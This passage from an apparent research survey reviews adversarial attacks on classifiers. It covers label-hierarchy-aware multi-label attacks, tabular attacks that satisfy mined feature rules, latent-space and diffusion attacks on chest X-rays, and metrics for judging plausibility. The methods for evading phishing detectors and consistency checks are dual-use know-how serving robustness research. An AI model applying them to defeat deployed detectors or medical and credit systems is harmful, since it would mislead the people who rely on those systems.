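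The published tables also lack a false-alarm rate, but the 2022 results suggest that it was low. An early version of GMLA that held the remaining labels fixed had a global detection rate of zero on all three models tested. If the clean predictions had often contained contradictions elsewhere in the tree, many of these would probably have remained after the attack and triggered the check.

### Thousands of labels

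Mahmood and Elhamifar tested what each part of GMLA contributes by attacking ASL on OpenImages with a budget of 0.05 and comparing the full attack with two reduced versions. Both reduced versions used the consistent target set. One ignored all the other labels, and the other added those labels' loss to the objective, as MLA-C does. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Targets | Naive fooling rate | Semantic-based fooling rate | Non-target flip rate |
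|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore other labels | 1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.53 |
| Add their loss | 1 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 0.30 |
| Full GMLA | 1 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.32 |
| Ignore other labels | 5 | 98.1 | 82.1 | 0.88 |
| Add their loss | 5 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 0.02 |
| Full GMLA | 5 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 0.06 |

Choosing the right labels accounts for nearly all the coherence here, since the version that ignored the other labels had almost the same semantic-based rate as full GMLA. The exception was attacks with two targets, where that version reached 77.9% and full GMLA reached 93.8%. The constraint mainly reduced side effects. With 9,600 labels and five targets, it lowered the flip rate for unrelated labels from 0.88% to 0.06%, or from about 84 labels per image to about six.

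Adding the other labels' loss worked with one target but failed with five. The same approach had reached 100% coherent success against ML-GCN on PASCAL VOC in 2022, so the conflict between gradients seems to matter mainly when there are many labels. Results also varied widely around the averages, depending on the target set. With five targets, full GMLA's semantic-based rate had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

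Most OpenImages labels cannot produce a contradiction in this test because the official hierarchy covers only 600 classes. Mahmood and Elhamifar drew about half of each target set from labels outside it. The 82% therefore means that the attack avoided contradictions in a small part of the label list.

### What a tree leaves out

A tree covers fewer relationships than the logical rules of Melacci and colleagues, and it sometimes conflicts with them. Their cat-and-motorbike example can be turned into a hierarchy with "cat" under "animal" and "motorbike" under "vehicle", where parents and children must appear together. This hierarchy permits "cat" with "animal", "motorbike" with "vehicle", no labels, and all four labels. The four rules reject the last two sets but allow "animal" alone and "vehicle" alone, which the hierarchy forbids.

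The empty set matters in practice. The sample of VOC 2007 photographs used in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* had an average of 1.3 labels per picture, so many pictures had just one. Removing that label and its parents leaves none. This result is consistent with the tree, but a rule that at least one class must hold would catch it. Many of GMLA's successes on PASCAL VOC might fail that test.

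At the other extreme, one attack in *Showing Many Labels* made ML-GCN predict all 20 VOC labels for every image it tried. That prediction would also satisfy the tree if the attacker switched on the parent classes too, because a tree cannot encode that two classes, such as sofa and aeroplane, rarely or never occur together.

WordNet can also conflict with common sense about how a dataset's labels relate. To turn its network of meanings into a tree, Mahmood and Elhamifar chose the word sense closest to each label's description and kept only one parent per class. In the resulting PASCAL VOC tree, "bus" comes under "public transport", which is a sibling of "vehicle", so a model could predict "bus" without "vehicle" and not violate the hierarchy. The condition that a parent label must appear with at least one of its children can also fail on correct labels, for example if an annotator marks a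 tractor as "vehicle" and the list has no entry for tractors.

GMLA's coherence rates are also based on yes-or-no labels, whereas Melacci and colleagues reject images based on the scores. If an attack lowers "car" to 0.48 and "vehicle" to 0.45, a cut-off of 0.5 makes both labels absent and the prediction coherent, but the penalty for "every car is a vehicle" is still 0.48 × 0.55, or 0.26. GMLA probably pushes most scores well past the cut-off, because its loss keeps improving beyond that point. Testing GMLA against a threshold on φ would show how often its images avoid rejection.

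As with MKA, a coherent prediction does not mean the input is plausible. GMLA's images were about as similar to the originals as MLA-U's, so the gain in coherence did not come from more natural images.

### Attacks based on correlation

Some attackers use statistical links between labels, instead of a hierarchy, to choose targets. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, compute a matrix of cosine distances between labels. To replace a label, they pick the one most strongly correlated with it. When any error is enough, they attack the label with the lowest confidence. They aim to succeed with a smaller change to the image, not to avoid detection.

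Choosing a strongly correlated label could also help an attacker evade the context-based detectors of Li and colleagues. But cosine distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish "every car is a vehicle" from "every vehicle is a car". *ProML* (2026) notes that most multi-label learning methods also treat label correlations as symmetric, although one label often implies another without the reverse being true. An attacker who relied on a symmetric matrix would know that "car" and "vehicle" are correlated, but not which can appear without the other.

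*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses the hierarchy from the top down. The attacker trains a substitute model on a few coarse labels, such as "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and alters a sentence until its coarse label changes. The paper's hypothesis is that the altered sentence will also change the real target's finer labels, which the attacker may not know. The attack uses the links between broad and narrow classes without computing a consistent set of labels.

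### One perturbation for every image

GMLA computes a new change for each photograph, while a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on many images. An attacker may want to remove any combination of labels, so covering 25 labels would take more than 33 million patterns, one for each combination. Mahmood and Elhamifar avoided this in 2025 by learning one pattern per label and adding up the patterns for the chosen targets.

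Patterns trained separately work poorly when added together. On 100 OpenImages classes with a budget of 0.05, a single pattern removed its target in 97.6% of images, but the sum of five succeeded in only 0.4%. The new method adds random mixtures of the other patterns while training each one, so that it still works when they are combined. It also keeps the patterns orthogonal. The better of its two versions had a success rate of 97.3% for one target and 95.2% for 20. The share of non-target labels that flipped rose from 0.72% to 1.67%.

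The 2025 paper reports no coherence rate, and its objective works against coherence by penalising any change outside the target set. An attack on "car" should therefore leave "vehicle" in place even when the picture contains no other vehicle. An attacker could probably fix this by computing the consistent target set for each photograph and adding the patterns for every label in that set. This would take little extra computation because the patterns already exist and the tree search is fast.

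## Constraining the input with feature rules and generative models

MKA and GMLA restrict the labels that the model predicts, but their only conditions on the image are the budget and the valid pixel range. Other attacks restrict the input itself. Some use feature rules, which specify which values and combinations of values an input can have. Others use a generative model, which learns from examples what inputs usually look like.

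A class rule is a condition on the model's scores, f(x′), so whether an input satisfies it depends on the model, while a feature rule is a condition on the input x′ alone. Checking one kind of rule cannot replace checking the other, because an input can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose a lender's model predicts "pays late" and "defaults", and every borrower who defaults also pays late. A record whose total debt does not match its listed debts violates a feature rule but could still get consistent labels. A poor model could also label a genuine record "defaults" without "pays late", which violates the class rule.

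### Feature rules in a loan record

The table shows part of an invented loan record.

| Feature | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 4 May 1985 | cannot change |
| Loan term | 36 months | 36 or 60 months |
| Mortgage debt | $90,000 | not negative |
| Card debt | $10,000 | not negative |
| Total debt | $100,000 | mortgage debt plus card debt |

An attack can keep the date of birth fixed by leaving it out of every update, and it can round the loan term to the nearest permitted value. The rule for total debt is harder to enforce, because changing one entry requires a change in another. Suppose an attack lowers the total to $94,000 and leaves the two debts alone, which creates a gap of $6,000. There are three common remedies:

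- A penalty adds a multiple of the gap to the attack's objective, much as MKA adds φ. The attack then tends to close the gap, but may leave a small one if that helps to cause an error.
- A projection moves the record to the nearest one that satisfies the rule. By straight-line distance, that record has a total of $96,000, a mortgage of $88,000 and card debt of $8,000. The move may also undo the error.
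- A repair step recalculates one entry from the others. Here it would reset the total to $100,000 and cancel the attack, so the attack has to change the debts themselves. Lowering the card debt to $4,000 would give a total of $94,000.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models and found that 38 enforced valid types and ranges, 33 kept some features fixed, and 28 respected relations between features. Only 13 did all three. Nineteen studies enforced relations explicitly, 14 with rules written by hand from knowledge of the field and five with rules extracted from data. Thirteen relied at least partly on indirect methods, mostly generative models.

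Few studies considered more than feasibility. Eleven considered plausibility, and six considered whether the correct answer stayed the same. The standard for plausibility varied. One study measured the distance to the nearest training record, while two required little more than whole numbers and values within range, which establishes only feasibility. Most of the attacks targeted models that give a single yes-or-no answer, so there was no other label for that answer to conflict with.

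### Rules mined from a database

Writing rules by hand takes expertise and has to be repeated for each new kind of data. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead mines the rules from the training data. Each rule is a denial constraint, which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, two loans cannot have the same amount, interest rate and term but different monthly payments. The mining program keeps a constraint if at most 1% of the training pairs break it, so that a few faulty records do not make it discard a useful rule.

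CaFA checks an altered record by comparing it with stored real ones. If a stored loan of $10,000 at 10% over 36 months has a monthly payment of $323, an altered loan with the same terms must have that payment too. The main experiments used 5,000 constraints, each with one stored record.

The attack begins with TabPGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) for tabular data. PGD is the standard step-by-step attack. TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range, rounds features that must be whole numbers, and replaces a category only with another valid one. No numerical feature may change by more than a thirtieth of its range. An optional extension runs TabPGD repeatedly and each time freezes the feature that contributed least to the error, so that fewer features change.

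A solver then projects the result onto the mined rules. CaFA lets the solver change at most half of the features, starting with the least constrained, and searches for the smallest number it must change to satisfy the rules. Keeping the other features fixed makes the model more likely to still misclassify the result.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested attacks on three yes-or-no tasks: detecting phishing websites, predicting which customers will buy a bank's product, and predicting who has a high income. The table gives the percentage of altered records that both fooled a standard neural network and satisfied the mined rules. C-PGD is an earlier gradient attack that penalizes broken rules. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a group of candidates and keeps the best.

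| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| PGD, then projection | 2.3 | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| C-PGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2, with rules | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| TabPGD alone | 19.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| CaFA (TabPGD, then projection) | 67.0 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| CaFA, changing fewer features | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
| Unaltered records that satisfy the rules | 95.4 | 88.3 | 84.7 |

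PGD caused an error on every record, but almost none of the results satisfied the rules. Projecting them afterwards helped only a little, so much of CaFA's advantage comes from making changes that suit tabular data from the start. On the phishing data, the projection reduced the share of records that fooled the model from 99.8% to 78.5%, although far more of the remaining successes were feasible.

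These figures depend heavily on the rule list. To measure its quality on the bank data, the team took real records that satisfied the mined rules and changed a value in each to break one of four hand-written rules. The list of 5,000 constraints rejected 75.1% of these altered records, while a list of 100 rejected 7.1%. A list of 3.5 million rejected all of them, but it also rejected 85.6% of unaltered records. As the lists improved, CaFA's success rate on the bank data fell from about 78% to about 30%. A high rate of feasible attacks can therefore result from a weak model or from weak rules.

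The researchers also tried to turn the altered records back into working web pages by editing 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the attacks' output. Up to about 55% of the edited pages evaded the detector. Using the mined rules worked no better than changing fewer features. The rules captured coarse relations, such as a web address having at least as many characters as digits, but missed subtler ones between the proportions of different kinds of link. One reason may be that, to save time, the team mined only rules that compare a feature with the same feature in another record. Such rules cannot directly express that one debt plus another equals the total.

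### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* describes CAP, which uses a penalty but changes its strength during the search. CAP looks for the smallest change that causes an error and satisfies every rule:

minimise ½‖δ‖² over δ, subject to gⱼ(x + δ) ≤ bⱼ for every rule j, and y·f(x + δ) < 0.

Here y is +1 or −1, and the model is right when its score f has the same sign as y. The rules can be any differentiable formulas, including ratios and products of features.

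A fixed penalty tends to leave small violations. Suppose the rest of the objective pushes with a constant force of 1 towards breaking a rule, and the penalty is ½ρv², where v is the size of the violation. The two forces balance when ρv = 1, so a penalty weight of 10 leaves a violation of 0.1. CAP adds another term, λv, and raises λ by ρv after each step. Here λ would rise from 0 to 1, cancelling the push, and the violation would fall to zero. CAP also increases ρ from time to time for any rule still broken. It handles the requirement to cause an error in the same way.

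The tests used loans from Lending Club, two network-traffic datasets, and sensor readings from a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution system. The table gives the percentage of records on which each attack caused an error without breaking a rule. The long search used about twice as many steps and, for MoEvA2, ten times as many candidates.

| Search and attack | Loans | Network traffic | Medical-device traffic | Water treatment | Water distribution |
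|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, PGD | 0.0 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 32.8 | 1.0 |
| Short, MoEvA2 | 19.4 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 3.8 |
| Short, CAP | 45.2 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 25.6 |
| Long, MoEvA2 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 28.0 |
| Long, CAP | 56.6 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 90.4 | 28.8 |

CAP did better in the short search. In the long search, MoEvA2 caught up with CAP and overtook it on loans, though each MoEvA2 step took about six times as much computing time. A defender who had tested only with CAP would have overestimated how well the loan model resists attack.

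The loan model was also poor. It classified 80.7% of test records correctly, while approving every application would have been correct for 80.3%. The loan results are therefore weak evidence about credit models that work well.

Another version of CAP learns a single change and adds it to every record. This fooled the model on 75.4% of unseen medical-device records but only 2.9% of loans. One reason is probably that the same change must fit many different loans. If the monthly payment depends on the amount and interest rate, an adjustment that is correct for one loan will be wrong for another.

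For the two water systems, CAP learned its rules entirely from the data. It looks for weights that make the weighted sum of an ordinary record's features close to zero. In the loan record, weights of 1 for total debt and −1 for each of the two debts would do this. On the water-treatment test data, the average sum was 0.010 for normal readings and 0.169 for readings taken during simulated cyberattacks, so the learned relation captures something about how the plant works.

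The resulting rule is loose, however. It requires the weighted sum of an altered record to be no more than one standard deviation above the normal average, but as written it sets no lower limit. The method also combines several relations into one sum, so violations of two relations could cancel out. CAP's 91.2% success on the water-treatment data therefore doesn't show that the altered readings were physically possible.

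### Searching the latent space of a table

A generative model can restrict the input without an explicit list of rules. In Stutz and colleagues' attack on images, for example, the attacker changes an input's code within the model's latent space, the set of possible codes, and decodes the result. The attack produces only realistic inputs if the decoder does.

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, use a variational autoencoder (VAE). It encodes each record as a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point, which encourages nearby codes to decode to similar records. Categories and numbers enter the network differently but end up in one code of 8 or 16 numbers. A change to the code can therefore alter both kinds of feature together. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

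reconstruction error + β·(difference between the codes and a standard normal distribution) + α·(classification error).

The last term comes from a small classifier that predicts a record's label from its code. It encourages the VAE to place different classes in different parts of the latent space, and it also made the reconstructions more accurate overall.

Given a record with code z, the attack solves

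minimise λ·max(f_y(x′) − f_other(x′) + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖² over δ, where x′ = dec(z + δ).

Here f_y is the logit of the correct class, and f_other is the highest logit among the other classes. With κ set to 0, as in the experiments, the first term is zero once f_other exceeds f_y. The second term keeps the change to the code small, but nothing directly limits the change to the record.

The table compares this attack with PGD on a standard neural network. All six tasks have one label per record. "Outliers" are altered records whose codes lie unusually far from those of the training data. All figures are percentages.

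| Task | Success, PGD | Success, VAE attack | Outliers, PGD | Outliers, VAE attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.8 | 51.0 | 78.2 | 16.5 |
| Phishing | 96.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 17.8 |
| German credit | 89.5 | 9.4 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Electricity prices | 62.6 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Digits from pen movements | 85.4 | 90.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Forest type | 95.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 36.1 |

On phishing, the VAE attack succeeded about as often as PGD and produced far fewer outliers. On electricity prices and digits, PGD produced almost no outliers, so there was nothing for the VAE attack to improve. He et al. describe PGD's budget as half of each feature's range, about 15 times CaFA's limit. With a smaller budget, PGD might have produced fewer outliers on the other tasks too.

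The outlier test uses the same VAE as the attack and examines the code instead of the decoded record, so a record with an ordinary code can pass even if its decoded values are wrong. On the German credit data, the VAE had only 1,000 records to learn from and reconstructed categories correctly just 74% of the time. Each record has 11 categories, so about three would be wrong on average before the attack changed anything, yet the test found no outliers.

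### Tables with several labels

*Multi-Label Black-box Attacks via Evolutionary Structured Many-objective Adversarial Perturbations*, an anonymous manuscript, applies a latent-space attack to multi-label tabular data. Its method, ML-MAP, trains the attack. The manuscript calls this adversarial training, a term that usually means training a classifier on adversarial examples to make it more robust. The three target models were trained only on unaltered data, and the attacker had no access to them while preparing the attack.

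ML-MAP learns one vector p and adds a small multiple of it to the code of every record:

z′ = z + 0.05p.

An evolutionary algorithm improves p together with a substitute classifier. It searches for a p that lowers the substitute's F1 on altered records, while the substitute must still perform well on ordinary ones. It also favours a short p and decoded records that are close to the originals. These objectives include no feature rules or class rules.

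Across nine datasets with 6 to 174 labels, the attack succeeded on 33% to 100% of records, and on at least 81% in each of the three largest datasets. The manuscript's experiments used a tenth of each test set, up to 1,000 records. That left only about 6, 15 and 18 records for the three smallest datasets, so their success rates are very uncertain.

The small samples also weaken the claim that the attack is hard to detect. A statistical test found no significant difference between original and altered records on seven datasets, but six of those samples had fewer than 80 records, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference. On the two largest datasets, with about 1,000 records each, the difference was clear.

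The attack may have been easier to detect from the predicted labels than from the altered features. On the genbase dataset, it reduced the F1 of two target models to zero, meaning they predicted no correct labels, yet only 4.7% of their individual yes-or-no decisions were wrong. The average genbase record has 1.25 of the 27 possible labels, so a model that predicted no labels would get about 4.6% of these decisions wrong. On the yeast dataset, the error rate was 30.1% under attack, compared with 30.3% for a model that predicted no labels. Both models therefore seem to have predicted almost no labels. If every record should have a label, Melacci and colleagues' rule that at least one class must hold would have exposed nearly all of these attacks.

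### Diffusion models and chest X-rays

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Pal and colleagues use one called Stable Diffusion to alter chest X-rays. They encode an X-ray as a code z₀ and mix it with random noise n:

z_noisy = √a·z₀ + √(1 − a)·n,

where a is between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the original remains. The diffusion model predicts the noise, and removing the predicted noise gives a new code, which a decoder turns back into an image. Substituting the first formula into this step gives

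new code = z₀ + √((1 − a)/a)·(n − predicted noise).

If the prediction were perfect, the original code would come back unchanged. The attack steers the prediction error. The diffusion model also takes a text prompt, which here describes a chest X-ray and contains one placeholder word with no fixed meaning. Pal and colleagues keep the diffusion model and the classifier fixed and adjust only the network that turns the prompt into numbers, until the decoded image misleads the classifier.

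The amount of noise affects how much the image can change. When a is 0.9, the new code differs from the old one by a third of the prediction error. When a is 0.5, it differs by the full error, so the attack can change the image more, but the result depends less on the original X-ray.

In the multi-label test, the objective rewarded errors on the diseases that were present, with another term to keep the image visually similar to the original. The diffusion attack reduced the classifier's AUC to between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than random guessing. In the test with one disease, the range was 0.39 to 0.56. Pal and colleagues report that attacks on the pixels did less damage. But the diffusion attack kept the successful image closest to the original without a fixed limit on how much the pixels could change, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger under the same limit.

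The attack also ignores how the labels relate. Suppose a system had a "no finding" label and a rule that every X-ray must have either that label or a disease label. An attack that removed every disease label without adding "no finding" would break the rule, no matter how realistic the image looked.

### Different ways to fail

Feature rules allow any input they don't forbid, so the rules for the loan record would accept a $90,000 mortgage for a student with no income. Adding rules can exclude such cases, but it can also exclude most real records, as CaFA's longest list does.

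A generative model is more likely to learn that such an applicant is unusual, but it learns exact relations only approximately. A decoder might produce a mortgage of $90,120, card debt of $9,870 and a total of $100,400. Each number looks reasonable, but the total is $410 too high, so a simple script would reject the record. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of the records from generative models broke a feasibility rule. A decoder also rewrites the whole record, so even the date of birth may change unless the attack restores it.

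A VAE is also weak on rare cases, because it learns by reducing its average reconstruction error and an unusual occupation contributes little to that average. The decoder may therefore replace the occupation with a more common one. The altered record would then look more typical than the original but describe a different person.

Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a partial remedy for some of these problems, which adds a repair step after the generative model so that its output satisfies linear rules such as the one for total debt. The repair can correct the sum, but it cannot recover an occupation that the decoder has replaced.

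Both approaches can also change the correct answer. Lowering the applicant's card debt by $6,000 and updating the total is feasible, but it makes the applicant a safer borrower, so approving the loan might now be correct. In the VAE attack, the classes occupy different parts of the latent space, so moving a code towards another class could produce a record that belongs to that class. The attack doesn't check for this. In the multi-disease X-ray test, the clinician's reading changed for about a quarter of the images.

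For tabular data, some researchers do not consider it a problem if an attack changes the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite the view that such an attack is still a real threat if the attacker can carry it out and gets the desired result. That is reasonable for a bank estimating its losses, but if the new prediction is correct, the attack does not reveal an error in the model.

### Restricting inputs and labels together

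None of the attacks in this section restricts both the input and the predicted labels. The CaFA and CAP experiments used binary classifiers, and those of He and colleagues used single-label tasks, so there were no class rules to apply. ML-MAP and the X-ray attack target multi-label models without using class rules. MKA and GMLA use relations between labels but have no feature rules or generative model.

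The parts could be combined. An attacker could change a code, decode it and minimise

(MKA's logit terms at x′) + αφ(x′) + c·(total violation of the feature rules at x′), where x′ = dec(z + δ).

With differentiable rules and a decoder, existing gradient methods could search for a solution. The search would probably be harder than for MKA alone, because each condition rules out some candidates and the terms' gradients may conflict, as they did in MLA-C.

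A successful result would also need more careful checking. Suppose the attack starts with a photograph of an albatross and produces a likely image to which the model assigns all the labels of an ostrich. The attack could do this by simply producing a picture of an ostrich, and the model's labels would then be correct. A small pixel budget would normally prevent this, but latent-space attacks often limit the change to the latent code instead, and a small change to the code can alter what the picture shows. Testing a combined attack would therefore require a person to relabel the altered inputs, or artificial data like Squiggles, where a program can compute the correct answer.

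## Measuring whether an adversarial example is plausible

When an attack constrains both the input and the labels, the altered input should resemble real data, obey any feature rules and keep its true labels, and the model's wrong labels should be coherent. Each of these properties has its own measures, and a good result on one is weak evidence of the others.

### Closeness to the original

The simplest measures compare an altered image with the original. Norms compare the two pixel by pixel, so they can exaggerate harmless changes. For example, shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values, even though a viewer wouldn't care about the difference.

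Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window x and the matching window y,

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)],

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σ_xy the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows lies between −1 and 1, and identical images score 1.

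LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a pretrained network computes from each image. In the notation used here, the formula in *GreedyPixel* (2025) is

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ wₗ · (average over positions of ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x′)‖²),

where Fₗ stands for the normalised features at layer l, and the weights wₗ come from training on people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports that LPIPS matches human vision better than traditional measures do.

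Neither scale has a natural point at which a change becomes visible, so it helps to score harmless edits as well. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 had a mean LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has mean LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for budgets of 8, 16 and 32 steps. The paper treats a low LPIPS as evidence of less measured distortion, not as proof that people can't see the change.

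An attacker can also optimise the measure directly. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that LPIPS, like other neural networks, is vulnerable to adversarial changes. Pal and colleagues' X-ray attack had an LPIPS of 0.167, compared with 0.608 for PGD. But in the multi-disease test, their attack minimised a similar feature-based loss during its search, and PGD did not. Pal and colleagues also point out that such scores cannot show that the diagnosis is unchanged.

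The score compares the altered image with only one real image, the original. Even a score that looks perfect doesn't guarantee that the altered image is plausible, because a small change can move it off the data manifold while keeping it very close to the original.

### Closeness of a whole set to real data

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of altered images with a set of real ones. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the means m and covariance matrices C of the two sets:

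FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2)).

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A low FID shows that the two sets have similar averages and variation, but not that any particular image is plausible. For example, if real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a set in which half the values are −1 and half are 1 has a distance of zero from them, even though it has no values near 0, where real values are most common. A few very strange images in a large set also barely affect the FID.

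Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, avoid FID as a main measure for two other reasons. An attack might fool the network that computes FID's features, and their images did not need to match the overall distribution of real images.

### Likelihood and distance under a model of the data

Some measures score each input against a model of ordinary data, which is closer to defining plausibility as likelihood. The most direct is the negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), but an image can have a high probability and still be unlike typical data. Suppose a model treats 3,072 pixel values as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The most probable image has every value at zero, like a plain grey square, but typical draws are at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from it. A test that flags only improbable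 images, such as the p-value test in PixelDefend, would accept the grey square.

Reconstruction error is the distance between an input and an autoencoder's copy of it. A low error shows that the autoencoder can represent the input. But the autoencoder may also copy some unusual inputs well and rare but genuine ones badly.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from an adversarial example to its k closest training examples. It needs no trained model, but it depends on the distance metric. An adversarial example made from a training image also passes easily, because the original is always close by.

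The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how features vary together:

d(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the ordinary data. Suppose income and spending each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Someone two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. Someone two above on income and two below on spending has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual on its own. The measure works poorly when the data form several clusters, because an empty gap between them may lie close to the overall mean.

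He and colleagues use this distance to combine attack success with in-distribution status. They compute it for each altered record's code in the VAE, label distant records as outliers, and define the in-distribution success rate as

IDSR = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate).

Against the standard neural network on the phishing data, PGD had an IDSR of zero because every record it altered was an outlier, while the VAE attack had an IDSR of 80.6%. On the income data, the VAE attack succeeded about half as often as PGD, but its IDSR was about twice as high, at 42.6% compared with 20.8%.

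The IDSR can differ from the share of records that both fool the model and stay in distribution, because the outlier rate covers all altered records, including those that failed to fool the model. If half the records fool the model and half are outliers, the IDSR is 25%, but the true share could be anything from 0% to 50%. Counting the records that meet both conditions would give the exact figure.

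The printed outlier test also seems too lenient. For normally distributed codes, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, but the paper compares the unsquared distance with the chi-squared cut-off. With eight dimensions, a record would count as an outlier only if its distance exceeded 15.5, instead of √15.5 (about 3.9). If the implementation follows the printed formula, the reported outlier rates are too low.

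All these measures depend on the reference data. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a study of attacks on particle-physics classifiers, researchers trained a detector on simulated collisions. When they tested it on real collisions, it labelled some unaltered events as adversarial, although those events were unusual only in comparison with the simulation.

### Share of rules satisfied

For feature rules, researchers can report the average share of rules that an input satisfies or the share of inputs that satisfy every rule. If there are 100 rules and every altered record breaks exactly one, the first figure is 99% and the second is zero. The second is more relevant to feasibility, since one impossible value is enough for a validation script to reject the record. Neither figure means much without the same figure for unaltered records, because some of those also broke CaFA's mined rules.

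In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delplanque and Genevès (2026) propose a Rule Violation Score that measures compliance with class rules separately from accuracy. They find that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how well their predictions comply with them.

Comparison with clean inputs is essential because violation rates vary widely. In tests by Buleshnyi and colleagues, the plain network often broke rules on four datasets but almost never on the other seven. *ROAD-R* (2022) introduced a dataset of driving scenes with logical rules, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), six leading models at the time broke this dataset's rules more than 90% of the time.

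A long rule list makes such a result more likely, and ROAD-R has 243 rules. If a model broke each rule independently in 1% of its predictions, 1 − 0.99²⁴³, or 91%, of its predictions would break at least one. A broken rule would then be almost useless as a sign of an attack.

### Human judgements of realism

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether images looked altered. They studied six attacks that change colours or use diffusion models, without a limit on the pixel norm. After checks for colour vision and understanding of the task, each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). Further checks removed inattentive participants.

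The table compares the ratings with a Fréchet distance. It has the same formula as FID but takes its features from a newer network.

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 548 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
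| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1,329 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |

The Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in exactly the reverse order of the human ratings. NCF, which often gave whole images unrealistic colours, had the best distance but the worst human rating.

Sample size may explain part of this reversal. The comparison included only successful attacks, about 2,700 images for NCF and about 240 for AdvPP, and estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be higher for small samples. A kernel distance, whose usual estimate avoids this problem, ranked AdvPP ahead of NCF. But it also ranked NCF well ahead of ACA and DiffAttack, which people had found more realistic. The best of the automatic measures, which scores images individually, rarely correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings.

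Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires strong evidence that the average ratings of altered and unaltered images differ by no more than 0.2. They chose it because finding no significant difference would not show that the altered images look as real as the unaltered ones. All six attacks failed the test, and even AdvPP had a gap of 1.11. The target classifier had been trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary model.

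The ratings for real images also depended on what else people saw. They fell from about 1.0 in the NCF test to 0.59 in the AdvPP test, probably because subtler alterations made participants suspicious of the real images too. A study should therefore report the gap between the ratings for real and altered images, as well as the rating for the altered ones.

Human studies should ask separately whether an image looks realistic and which label is correct. *SCOOTER* counts an attack as successful only if people would give the original and modified images the same label, but its participants rated only whether images looked modified. Images from the ACA attack often resembled their originals only vaguely, so people might have labeled them differently. *SCOOTER*'s definition of success also assumes that each image has one correct label. For a multi-label classifier, people would have to confirm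 every label that the attack changed and check that no new label had become correct.

### Errors that keep the true answer

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026; first posted in 2025) separates attacks that keep the true answer from those that change it. It assumes a known function that gives the true score of any input. An attack is "consistent" if it flips the model's prediction and leaves the true score exactly unchanged. This use of "consistent" concerns the correct answer, unlike "coherent", which refers to whether the predicted labels fit together.

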